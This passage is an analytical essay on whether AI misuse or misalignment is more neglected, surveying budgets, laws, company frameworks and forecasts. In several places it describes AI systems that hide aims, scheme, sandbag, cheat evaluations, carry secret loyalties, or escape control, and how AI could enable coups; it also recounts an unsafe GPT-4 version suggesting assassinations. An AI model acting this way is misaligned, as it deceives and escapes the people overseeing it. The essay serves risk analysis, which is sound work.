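These studies concern floods and storms, and voters may judge terrorism differently. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that in elections from 1970 to 2006, voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage but reacted far more strongly to how those officials responded to it. Voters would probably punish a politician who ignored a warning about terrorists more than one who neglected a levee. That may be why biodefence spending held up for so long, even though the voter study would lead one to expect neglect.

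### Where protection did improve

Some societies have reduced new dangers substantially. Bernardi and colleagues credit part of the fall in British pedestrian deaths to speed limits and safety campaigns. In their other example, smoking, governments took decades to act after the harm was widely understood, so the delay can be very long even when there are many victims and the cause is known.

They describe adaptation to AI as a cycle. People identify a risk and how it leads to harm, find and compare possible responses, then put one in place and measure whether it works. Each round depends on shared understanding between government, companies, researchers and the public, on institutions with the money and skill to act, and often on cooperation between countries. They expect AI to be harder to adapt to than smoking, because it often contributes to harm indirectly and may change faster than institutions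 can respond.

AI-made sexual imagery follows this cycle. In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in by AI. Virginia made it a crime to share such images in 2019. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, and it became law the following month, more than seven years after the first Reddit videos. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It gave websites another year to set up a process for removing reported images within 48 hours.

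Europe took longer by that measure. The EU's bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). That is nine years after the Reddit videos and about three years after the harms from openly released image models that Bernardi and colleagues cite, which include both kinds of material. But around the start of 2026, users of the social network X publicly used the chatbot Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The EU's new rules entered into force about seven months later, in July. Governments can evidently move fast when an outrage is large enough and they can attach a ban to a law already passing through parliament.

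The American law mostly punishes people after they publish an image and helps victims get it taken down. The European bans are part of the AI Act, which regulates suppliers and users of AI systems, so they may prevent some images from being made. Neither can recall an open model that someone has already downloaded. Still, the forecast fits this kind of harm best, because the victims are identifiable and sympathetic, the offence recurs every day, and few powerful people want to defend it.

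AI-assisted hacking drew attention much sooner. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. A congressional committee held a hearing about five weeks later. A hearing doesn't add staff or money, though it can lead to both. Some of the money had come before the harm. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. Cybersecurity was already a profession with customers and budgets, so the new problem went to existing defenders and nobody had to found a new field.

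### When the first attack is the worst one

The forecast fits an engineered pandemic badly, because the first attack could kill millions. Bernardi and colleagues make a related point that a society can suffer permanent damage while it is still on its first round of learning. The G20 panel warned in 2025 that AI, together with advances in DNA synthesis and gene editing, had lowered the technical barriers to engineering pathogens.

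A good reply is that the anthrax letters and COVID-19 have already served as warnings, and neither needed any AI. Governments therefore don't have to wait for an AI-assisted attack to start spending, and the United States alone already spends billions of dollars a year. Around 65% of the need that ASPR projects to 2029 is for emerging infectious diseases and tools that work against many threats at once, which is what one would want against a new virus.

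But the reply supports only part of the forecast. It shows that those warnings will leave the world with better vaccine factories, but not that anyone will pay to keep dangerous help out of AI models, check orders for synthetic DNA or catch a plot early. The history of biodefence suggests that this kind of prevention gets a few percent of the money. ASPR's highest priorities, respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections, are sensible, but both are existing problems. Responsibility is also divided. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supply chains, told reporters that this division kept the government from setting clear priorities and that the agencies' plan lacked a cohesive strategy.

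So it is reasonable to expect a lot of effort on surviving a pandemic, but not to expect enough on preventing a deliberate one. A funder who concludes from the total budget that "biosecurity" is crowded would be mistakenly counting money for survival as money for prevention.

### When the people in charge misuse AI

The forecast also assumes that the authorities want to stop the misuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the case where the authorities don't. It considers how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power.

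Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove a check on coups. Today, someone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. AI that can do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary. The three describe how such a coup could happen in different ways. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader rather than the law. A company executive could build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves, with its abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy, while everyone else used something weaker.

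Early harm doesn't reliably lead to outside help in any of these cases. The first clear sign that an AI has a secret loyalty might be the coup itself. If a president is plotting the coup, the security services already answer to the president.

One counterargument is that many powerful people have reasons to prevent a coup. Legislators, judges, generals, rival companies and foreign governments would all lose from one, and they don't need a new theory of AI to understand why. Prevention may also be cheap compared with a vaccine stockpile. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems so that no single group has exclusive access. A parliament could require much of this without a large budget.

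This seems right, but it depends on timing more than the other cases do. The people who would object have leverage only while a leader still needs them. If they wait for a visible abuse before insisting on audits, they may need permission from the person who committed it. Expected future effort should therefore count for very little here unless it comes before AI can replace soldiers and officials.

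Some of the necessary research overlaps with work on misalignment. A model that secretly serves its developer's chief executive looks much like a model with a hidden aim of its own to everyone outside the plot. A method that finds one may well find the other, so a year of research on detecting hidden aims can also reduce a kind of misuse that police will probably never work on.

### When defenders fall behind

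A third difficulty is that agencies may respond promptly and still fall behind. Suppose a government doubles its spending on cyber defence while AI makes attacks ten times cheaper. Judged by the budget, the problem would be getting plenty of attention, but attacks could still be shutting down hospitals' computers. Bernardi and colleagues worry more generally that AI may create new problems faster than institutions can build the capacity to deal with them.

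They also offer the best answer to it. Defenders can use AI too, and a handful of companies usually have the most capable systems before similar ones become widely available. If those companies give defenders early access to a new system, the defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker systems discover them. This works well for a large software firm that can push an update to every customer overnight, but less well for a small water company with old equipment and nobody responsible for installing updates.

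A problem also isn't neglected just because defenders are losing. If thousands of well-paid professionals are failing to keep up with attackers, one more person is unlikely to make much difference unless they bring something the others lack. They are more likely to find opportunities in work that commercial defenders leave undone, such as protecting organisations that can't afford to pay them.

### Which misuse can be left to others?

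We can predict future effort better if we know who is misusing the system and how large the first visible event is likely to be than if we know only that the risk is misuse.

| Who misuses AI | First events are small and frequent | First event may be a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and terrorists | Fraud, ordinary hacking, sexual imagery: enough effort is likely, often years late | Engineered pandemic: much effort on treatment, too little on prevention |
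| Governments and company leaders | Surveillance, censorship: visible to critics, but the authorities may not act | AI-enabled coup: little effort is likely in time |

In the first of these cases, "enough" means enough to keep the harm at a level people tolerate, as they do with some burglary. This case also depends on defenders keeping roughly level with attackers. It doesn't include state hackers who attack power grids, because they have more resources than criminals and a single success could do great damage.

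In the earlier example with invented totals, a person had to be about 89% sure that help would come for misuse before that expectation could justify preferring misalignment. That much confidence is defensible for AI-assisted fraud or sexual imagery. It is hard to justify for preventing an engineered pandemic, because governments have spent so little on prevention even after an actual biological attack. For a coup by the people who control the AI, there is hardly any record to base it on.

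## Where have governments, security agencies and firms put their effort so far?

Governments have recently announced more money for defence against biological and cyber attacks than for work on misaligned AI. In Britain, which has given figures for both, the first amount is probably less than four times the second. Companies and academics publish a great deal on misalignment, but the largest recent survey of their work leaves out most work on misuse, so it can't show which of the two gets more research.

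### Britain

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on threats such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all forms of misuse, so the new name looked like a move away from misalignment.

The AI Security Institute has kept working on misalignment. Of the seven research areas it gives as examples, cyber misuse and safeguards are about misuse, while alignment, control and autonomy are mostly about misalignment. Autonomy includes whether a system could copy itself or escape attempts to control it. The other two, AI's influence on people and the resilience of society, could go under either heading. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it gives no breakdown by area, so some areas could be much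 larger than others.

Its grants are easier to sort, because the Alignment Project, a fund the institute leads, pays outside researchers to work on alignment and control. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported the fund's launch in July 2025, a week after the White House called for similar funding. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, public bodies in Canada and Australia, and several philanthropic funders. Separate totals for government, company and philanthropic spending could therefore include the same grant three times.

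The institute also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, it covers AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Between these two programmes, alignment gets more than five times as much funding as misuse.

The government's autumn 2026 Budget reversed that ratio. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), by a trade association for technology companies, counts at least £415 million for AI security:

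- £165 million for biosecurity
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in the country's computer systems
- £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". That brings the total to £455 million.

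About 65% of this money is for biosecurity and cyber defence, and about 9% is for the unit that deals with rogue agents. The remaining 26% goes to the AI Security Institute, which works on both risks. Misalignment's share is therefore between 9% and 35%, depending on how the institute divides its part. The government hasn't said how many years the institute's £120 million will cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

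The biosecurity money in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is for surviving an outbreak, as was most American spending after the anthrax letters. The plan allocates £100 million to a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million to surveillance and medical countermeasures. None of this money is for preventing an AI model from helping to design a pathogen, although the AI Security Institute's separate work on safeguards addresses that risk.

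### The United States

The American counterpart also started as an AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

When the centre evaluates AI for national security threats, it is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list doesn't include loss of control. The words "such as" mean it could still be covered, but a focus on "demonstrable" risks favours what Wei Dai calls legible problems over hidden aims.

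The centre does some work on misalignment under other names. It has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is a form of misalignment even when the cheating is harmless. It also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in systems built by foreign adversaries, and the methods for finding deliberate backdoors may also help to find aims that American developers gave their systems by accident.

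Much of the centre's work concerns neither risk. In March, NIST (2026) gave it five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the centre's budget at $11 million and reported a request to raise it to $28 million in 2027. It listed cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and the analysis of Chinese models among the reasons for the increase. Yet the same request would cut NIST's overall budget from about $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects that Congress adds itself.

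The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's current operating budget a little higher, at $15 million, and considers it too small for the job. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Britain already spends about that much on its AI Security Institute, whose £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025. That is eight times the lower figure for the American centre's budget.

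NIST's other work also emphasises misuse. It runs a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advise on AI measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups. One is on chemical and biological security and none is on loss of control, though the groups on testing and on risks could include it. In November 2026 the centre asked for public comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" usually means how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon.

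Britain's published effort therefore covers both risks, while America's is mostly on misuse. A researcher would conclude that governments had almost entirely neglected misalignment if they looked only at Washington, but might conclude the opposite if they looked only at the Alignment Project.

### What the laws cover

Lawmakers have been more willing than the American centre to name loss of control as a risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks from their most advanced models: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

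California's frontier AI act, also from 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model does. The definition covers models that give expert help with such weapons, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user. Developers must also tell the state if, outside a test, a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. That clause comes closer to covering hidden aims than anything in the American centre's remit.

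The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 covered mass harm from weapons and from crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. The second category could include crimes by a misaligned system, but also crimes by a system that a criminal deliberately set loose.

The British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks as well as AI-powered attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The changes would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses.

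Naming a risk in law takes a government little effort, so these laws are better evidence of which risks legislators have heard of than of how much work anyone is doing on them. The laws do make companies do some work, but the California act mostly requires developers to publish their plans and report incidents. A company could meet that requirement for loss of control with a few people and a careful document, without finding any new way to detect a model's hidden aims.

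### Companies and foundations

AI companies publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. In the versions in force in 2025, the thresholds were clearer for misuse than for misalignment. OpenAI's thresholds covered help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put hiding abilities from testers and undermining safeguards on a separate list of subjects for further research, although it also described safeguards it might need against a misaligned model.

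Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 were for weapons and for AI that could automate AI research. If a model crossed the research threshold, Anthropic had to argue that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing misaligned aims. Both frameworks therefore covered misalignment mostly through thresholds for what a model could do.

One reason for this is that misuse is easier to test for. A developer can give novices a biology task with and without the model and measure how much the model helps. No comparable test shows that a model has bad aims, so developers instead ask whether it could do serious damage if it had them. This is sensible, but it means that a company can have a detailed plan for misuse and a much vaguer one for misalignment, even while employing more people on misalignment.

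Counts of published research show more of what companies actually do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They picked out three subjects that had few or no papers and that companies had little reason to take up later: safety among many interacting AI systems, systems designed to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them.

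The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a newer survey of the whole field from the consultancy Arb Research, collects about 800 links. It lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad task makes it behave badly in general, and 24 on theory and tools for aligning several AI systems at once. So at least two of the three gaps had begun to fill a year later. Academics and non-profits did some of this work, though, and the forecast of neglect was only about companies.

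The survey's largest staff estimate is for what it calls iterative alignment, or adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own output. It estimates that this work has more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense", mostly in the teams that turn a raw model into a product. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. If the two estimates cover the same people, over half of the field works on making commercial models behave better, which companies have reasons to pay for anyway.

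The counts for work more closely related to hidden aims are harder to interpret. The survey lists 22 outputs on control, 17 on monitoring a model's written reasoning, 11 on detecting lies and deception, and 7 on testing for scheming, where a model secretly pursues an aim while pretending to comply. One output might be a blog post and another two years' work by a large team. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly captured legible work. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose research the survey covers, complained that a language model seemed to have invented some of the titles listed under the company's name.

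The survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, counts 6 papers that test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons and 29 that test for deception, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests). These counts are not a fair comparison of the two risks, because the reviewers chose to leave out misuse, along with policy and automated cybersecurity. The 6 papers are only the ones that happened to fit their scheme.

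Foundation grants are also hard to classify as work on misuse or misalignment. Early in 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research on subjects ranging from jailbreaks to models that deceive their developers. Defences against jailbreaks help prevent misuse, but they also make a model's good behaviour more reliable in general, so a grant for them could count as spending on either risk.

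### A forecast from 2020

Andrew Critch, who works on AI risk, published a forecast of neglect early enough to check. His *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) scores ten research areas on how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030, with 10 meaning extremely neglected. He didn't score misuse, so the forecast is about which parts of misalignment other people would take up.

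He expected preference learning, or teaching AI systems what people want, to fall from 1 to 0, because advertisers had always needed to predict what people want and companies would need to do the same for their products. He seems to have been right, since at least 500 people now work on iterative alignment. He also expected interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions, to fall from 6 to 2, because it would help developers build products faster. The survey's two largest interpretability topics had 77 outputs between them in 2025, which is consistent with the large drop he expected.

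He was much less optimistic about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how agents make decisions. He thought MIRI did about half of the world's work on it and that universities wouldn't take it up by default, so he expected its score to fall only from 8 to 7. The 2025 survey lists 10 outputs on agent foundations.

Critch expected all ten areas to become less neglected, and AI research as a whole has boomed, so growth in these areas isn't surprising. It is more impressive that he predicted the order, with the areas that have commercial uses attracting the most work and the most theoretical one attracting little. Still, he called his scores "entirely subjective", 2030 is some years away, and he wasn't scoring the number of outputs.

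Critch also scored each area on how much it would help prevent catastrophe, and he gave preference learning only 1 out of 10. He thought progress on it would mainly help companies release products sooner, leaving less time for treaties on AI. On that view, hundreds more people could work on preference learning without making catastrophe much less likely. He gave interpretability 8, partly because it could help institutions understand and trust one another's AI systems. Someone who accepts these scores should care much more about which area of misalignment they work on than about the total effort going into misalignment.

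His essay also suggests why official remits favour measurable risks. Governments can more easily demand something from companies once researchers have shown it is possible. If a solution is still ten years away, a company can call the demand unreasonable. Officials can already ask for a test of whether a model helps novices with biology, but they can't yet ask for proof that it has no hidden aims. Research towards such a proof might therefore attract government effort that would otherwise never come.

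### Why the totals mislead

The main figures are as follows.

| Effort | Amount | Source and date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | AI Security Institute, undated | Division between risks |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in total | UK government, February 2026 | Work on misuse; research outside the fund |
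| New British money for AI security | £455 million in total | techUK and Professional Security, autumn 2026 | Existing budgets; secret spending |
| America's testing centre | $11 million in 2026, $28 million requested for 2027 | Gates and Szakal, June 2026 | Other agencies; division between risks |
| Iterative alignment | Over 500 full-time workers | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Most other alignment work; misuse |
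| Papers testing for deception, scheming or sandbagging | 29 | *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* | Unpublished tests; size of each project |

In the British Budget, the share of money assigned to each risk depends heavily on the method of counting. Counting every pound that could help against misuse gives £415 million, or 91% of the total, for biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute. Counting the same way for misalignment gives £290 million, or 64%, for the institute, the unit for rogue agents and cyber defence, which is included because an escaped AI system could exploit the same software flaws as a criminal. The two shares add up to 155% because the institute and cyber defence count towards both.

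To avoid double counting, one could split the institute's £120 million equally between misuse and misalignment, assign all the biosecurity and cyber money to misuse, and assign the money for the rogue agents unit to misalignment. Misuse then gets £355 million and misalignment £100 million, a ratio of 3.6. If only a tenth of the biosecurity money counts as spending on preventing an attack, misuse gets about £207 million and the ratio falls to about 2.

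All of these ratios are small by 80,000 Hours' standard, under which even a tenfold gap counts as close. They also exclude anything either risk received before the Budget. They are a reason to think new British money favours misuse, but a weak reason to switch from one risk to the other.

Evaluations are the hardest work to classify as addressing misuse or misalignment. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 by May 2026. Developers often give the centre models with some or all of their safeguards removed. If such a model can break into a power company's network, the result shows what a hacker could do with stolen weights and what the model could do by itself if it were misaligned. The test gives little evidence of whether the model would actually do this, so it counts fully as work on misuse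 but only partly as work on misalignment.

Some of the effort is secret. The centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let experts from across the government run tests in classified settings. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He noted that a recent executive order had also given AI tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. These bodies usually deal with foreign states, criminals and cyberattacks, so their hidden spending probably goes mostly to misuse. If so, published figures make misuse look more neglected than it is.

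Secret work may also be less useful to everyone else. If an intelligence agency finds a way to stop AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, a hospital that never hears of it is no safer, and outside researchers may spend a year rediscovering it. For them the problem is still neglected in practice, even though the agency has solved part of it.

Finally, some kinds of work cost more than others. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory will cost £100 million, nearly four times as much as the whole Alignment Project, but laboratories cost more than mathematicians do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which presumably cost them less to supply. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, which its £66 million budget doesn't reflect. A researcher who wants to know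 whether anyone needs help finding hidden aims will learn more from counting the teams working on it, and asking what each would do with one more person, than from comparing budgets.

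## Is misalignment being left until it is too late?

Few people are looking for hidden aims in AI systems, but that would matter much less if governments and companies took over the search in time. Some people who know the field well expect them to. If they are right, governments and companies will deal with both misalignment and misuse, so the usual reason for prioritizing misalignment over misuse is wrong.

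### A forecast that governments will respond

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, made a detailed case for this in November 2023. He thought people who worry about AI catastrophe had long relied on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which nobody outside their community does anything serious about misaligned AI until it is too late. One of his examples was a story by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher. In it, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and an AI model tries to start a cult to free itself, then tries to escape from its data centre. People worry, but they forget the news as quickly as they would an oil spill.

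Stefan Schubert, who has called this kind of expectation "sleepwalk bias", found the story implausible. People understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't make them expect worse ones. The harm in the story comes from a new and poorly understood technology that grows much more powerful every year, so Schubert expected people to react far more strongly.

Barnett thought that the events of 2023 supported Schubert's view. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, Congress had held a hearing, and leading AI scientists had signed the statement about extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Barnett thought the timing suggested that officials were reacting to the new language models, not to lobbying by effective altruists.

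He expected the rules to get stricter as AI improved. He argued that people often think ahead and listen to experts, and that they need little persuading that AI shouldn't kill everyone. Because AI would improve noticeably over several years, researchers would have time to demonstrate and study failures such as deception. If deception turned out to be very hard to catch, evidence of that would accumulate too, and regulators would adjust.

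Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. For example, a developer might have to test a model in a simulation, question it after altering its weights to make it "drunk", or train a second model as a lie detector. The developer might also search the model's internal workings for hidden motives, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the rest. Barnett didn't claim that any of these methods would catch every deception.

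If he is right, governments will regulate AI anyway, so persuading them to do it has little marginal value, and it is more useful to make the rules good. Barnett worried about clumsy rules. For example, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying itself was legal, and some critics think it discouraged cryptography research.

### Whose effort does the forecast include?

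One critic replied that people already worried about AI catastrophe deserved much of the credit for what governments did in 2023, and that progress might stall without them. Barnett saw little value in predicting what would happen without these people, since they would almost certainly keep trying to influence policy.

That is a fair answer for someone who wants to know what American law will look like in 2035. But a researcher choosing between misuse and misalignment needs to know what others will do if the researcher does nothing. If good rules arrive only because several hundred people spend their careers on them, then a forecast of good rules that already counts their work is no reason for them to stop.

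The same critic bet that Barnett's prediction would come true, but expected deception to remain mostly unsolved in 2035. Both can happen, because a law can require every developer to use a lie detector even if it doesn't work. Barnett had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies he still didn't expect governments to adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that would work on a model deliberately hiding its aims.

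Barnett's forecast could also come true even if the rules arrive too late. He raised his range to about 75–94% for futures in which transformative AI arrives before 2035, but the forecast would still be correct if transformative AI arrived in 2030 and Congress required tests for deception in 2033.

### Three years later

Barnett's clearest piece of evidence didn't last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

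Some of the policy then returned. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A president who disliked regulation had responded to evidence, roughly as Barnett predicted. But the evidence was about what models could do, and nobody had to show that a model had bad aims.

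Congress has moved more slowly. The headline of Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) fairly summarizes where Congress stood in September. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

Lawmakers have plenty of proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would make developers report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI, which it defines partly by whether a system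 can keep running when a person tries to shut it down. None of the bills, as the law firm describes them, specifically requires a test for deception. The closest existing rule is probably California's, which requires developers to report certain deceptions but not to look for them.

Voters do seem to be paying attention. In a September poll that AP helped run, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That figure is weaker evidence of concern about misalignment, because many people dislike data centres for their effect on electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

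The Democrats, who want more regulation, won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join the Democrats.

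Barnett therefore seems right about public concern but, so far, too optimistic about American law. No federal statute passed in the first three years of his forecast, but eight years remain, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Still, a researcher who relied on it in 2023 would have gone three years without the help Barnett predicted.

### Will researchers fix what they find?

Rohin Shah made a similar forecast four years before Barnett, but about AI researchers instead of regulators. He was then a PhD student at Berkeley, and was later first author on Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he guessed there was roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists did nothing more to prevent it.

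His main reason was that AI systems would probably improve gradually and fail in small ways before they failed catastrophically, and that researchers would fix the cause of each failure. He knew that many people disagreed with this last point and expected companies to "hack around" a failure, treating the symptom and putting the system back into use.

Shah's counterexample was fairness. After somebody noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people worse than others, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. This is decent evidence that researchers take up a problem once they can see it. It is weaker evidence about hidden aims in AI systems, because victims of unfairness can complain and anyone can compare error rates across groups.

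He did consider hidden aims. He thought that if AI ever caused extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system doing the same. He thought researchers would notice that a system had withheld information and investigate, but he admitted that they might be unable to tell whether it had done so on purpose. They could easily blame unfamiliar data instead, and he had no particular argument that they wouldn't.

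Gradual improvement matters more than anything else in his forecast. He guessed that the chance of doom would be 70% or more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. He counted even fast progress as gradual if people had a system twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, with enough time at each stage to correct what went wrong. Progress could be gradual in this sense for years and then stop being so if AI took over AI research.

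Shah called his number extremely rough and thought 90% might sound much too confident. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, found the number unusually high. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Shah thought nobody had very compelling arguments that AI would be either dangerous or safe by default.

Someone who accepts Shah's forecast of a 90% chance that other people will fix misalignment can still reasonably work on it. An extra year of work does the most good in futures where other people don't fix the problem, and in the forecast those futures end in extinction.

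### What companies gain from alignment

Shah also doubted that companies would race ahead with no thought for safety, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. A more ordinary reason to expect companies to work on alignment is that customers pay for it.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software. If the agent deletes a customer's files against instructions, the customer complains and may switch to a competitor. If the agent helps the customer steal from a bank, the customer has no complaint and the bank bears the loss. The company has a direct commercial reason to prevent the first failure, but only an indirect reason, such as fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, to prevent the second. On this argument, companies will solve misalignment by default and neglect misuse.

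OpenAI's GPT-4 illustrates the difference. According to Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, OpenAI first used human feedback to make the model as helpful as possible, and only then trained it to refuse harmful requests. A tester tried the version in between, posing as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and received a suggestion to assassinate leading figures in the field, with names and reasons. That version was doing what its user asked. OpenAI never suggested that it would release that version, so companies clearly don't ignore misuse, but protecting people who weren't customers took a separate round of training.

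The argument applies to much of alignment. Over 500 people already work on adjusting the behaviour of commercial models, and a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts is easier to sell. Guest and colleagues conclude that governments and foundations add little by funding such work, because their money may only replace what companies would have spent.

But a model with a hidden aim may also follow instructions and please customers, as long as that serves the aim. Guest and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing large-scale harm of this sort. A company learns within days whether users like a new model, but may have no way to measure whether the chance of a catastrophe has fallen. When two companies are closely matched, each also has a reason to move people from work whose results it can't measure to work that wins customers.

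A company also bears only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $50 million on research that reduces the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. The research is worth $1 billion to the world. But it is worth only $10 million to the company's shareholders, because the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so they would rather not pay for it. The same calculation applies to a catastrophe caused by misuse, so it doesn't show that either risk is more neglected. It shows only that customers' demands won't lead companies to spend enough on preventing either one. Guest and colleagues haven't tried to measure how much of the risk real companies bear.

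Shah's point about extinction partly answers this, since executives would lose their lives as well as their shares. But people often accept danger to themselves. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of its buyers took them. An executive may also believe that a competitor will build the same system a month later regardless, so holding back seems to sacrifice a great deal without protecting anyone.

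Commercial alignment work can increase the danger. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose an agent misbehaves so often that no customer will buy it. Its developer then fixes the common failures but leaves a rare one that could shut down a power grid. The agent is now better aligned, but the public is in more danger because the developer can sell it.

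So the commercial argument reverses the usual ranking for only one part of misalignment. Making AI systems do what customers want is probably less neglected than preventing misuse, but finding aims that customers never notice probably remains more neglected, unless something forces companies to look for them.

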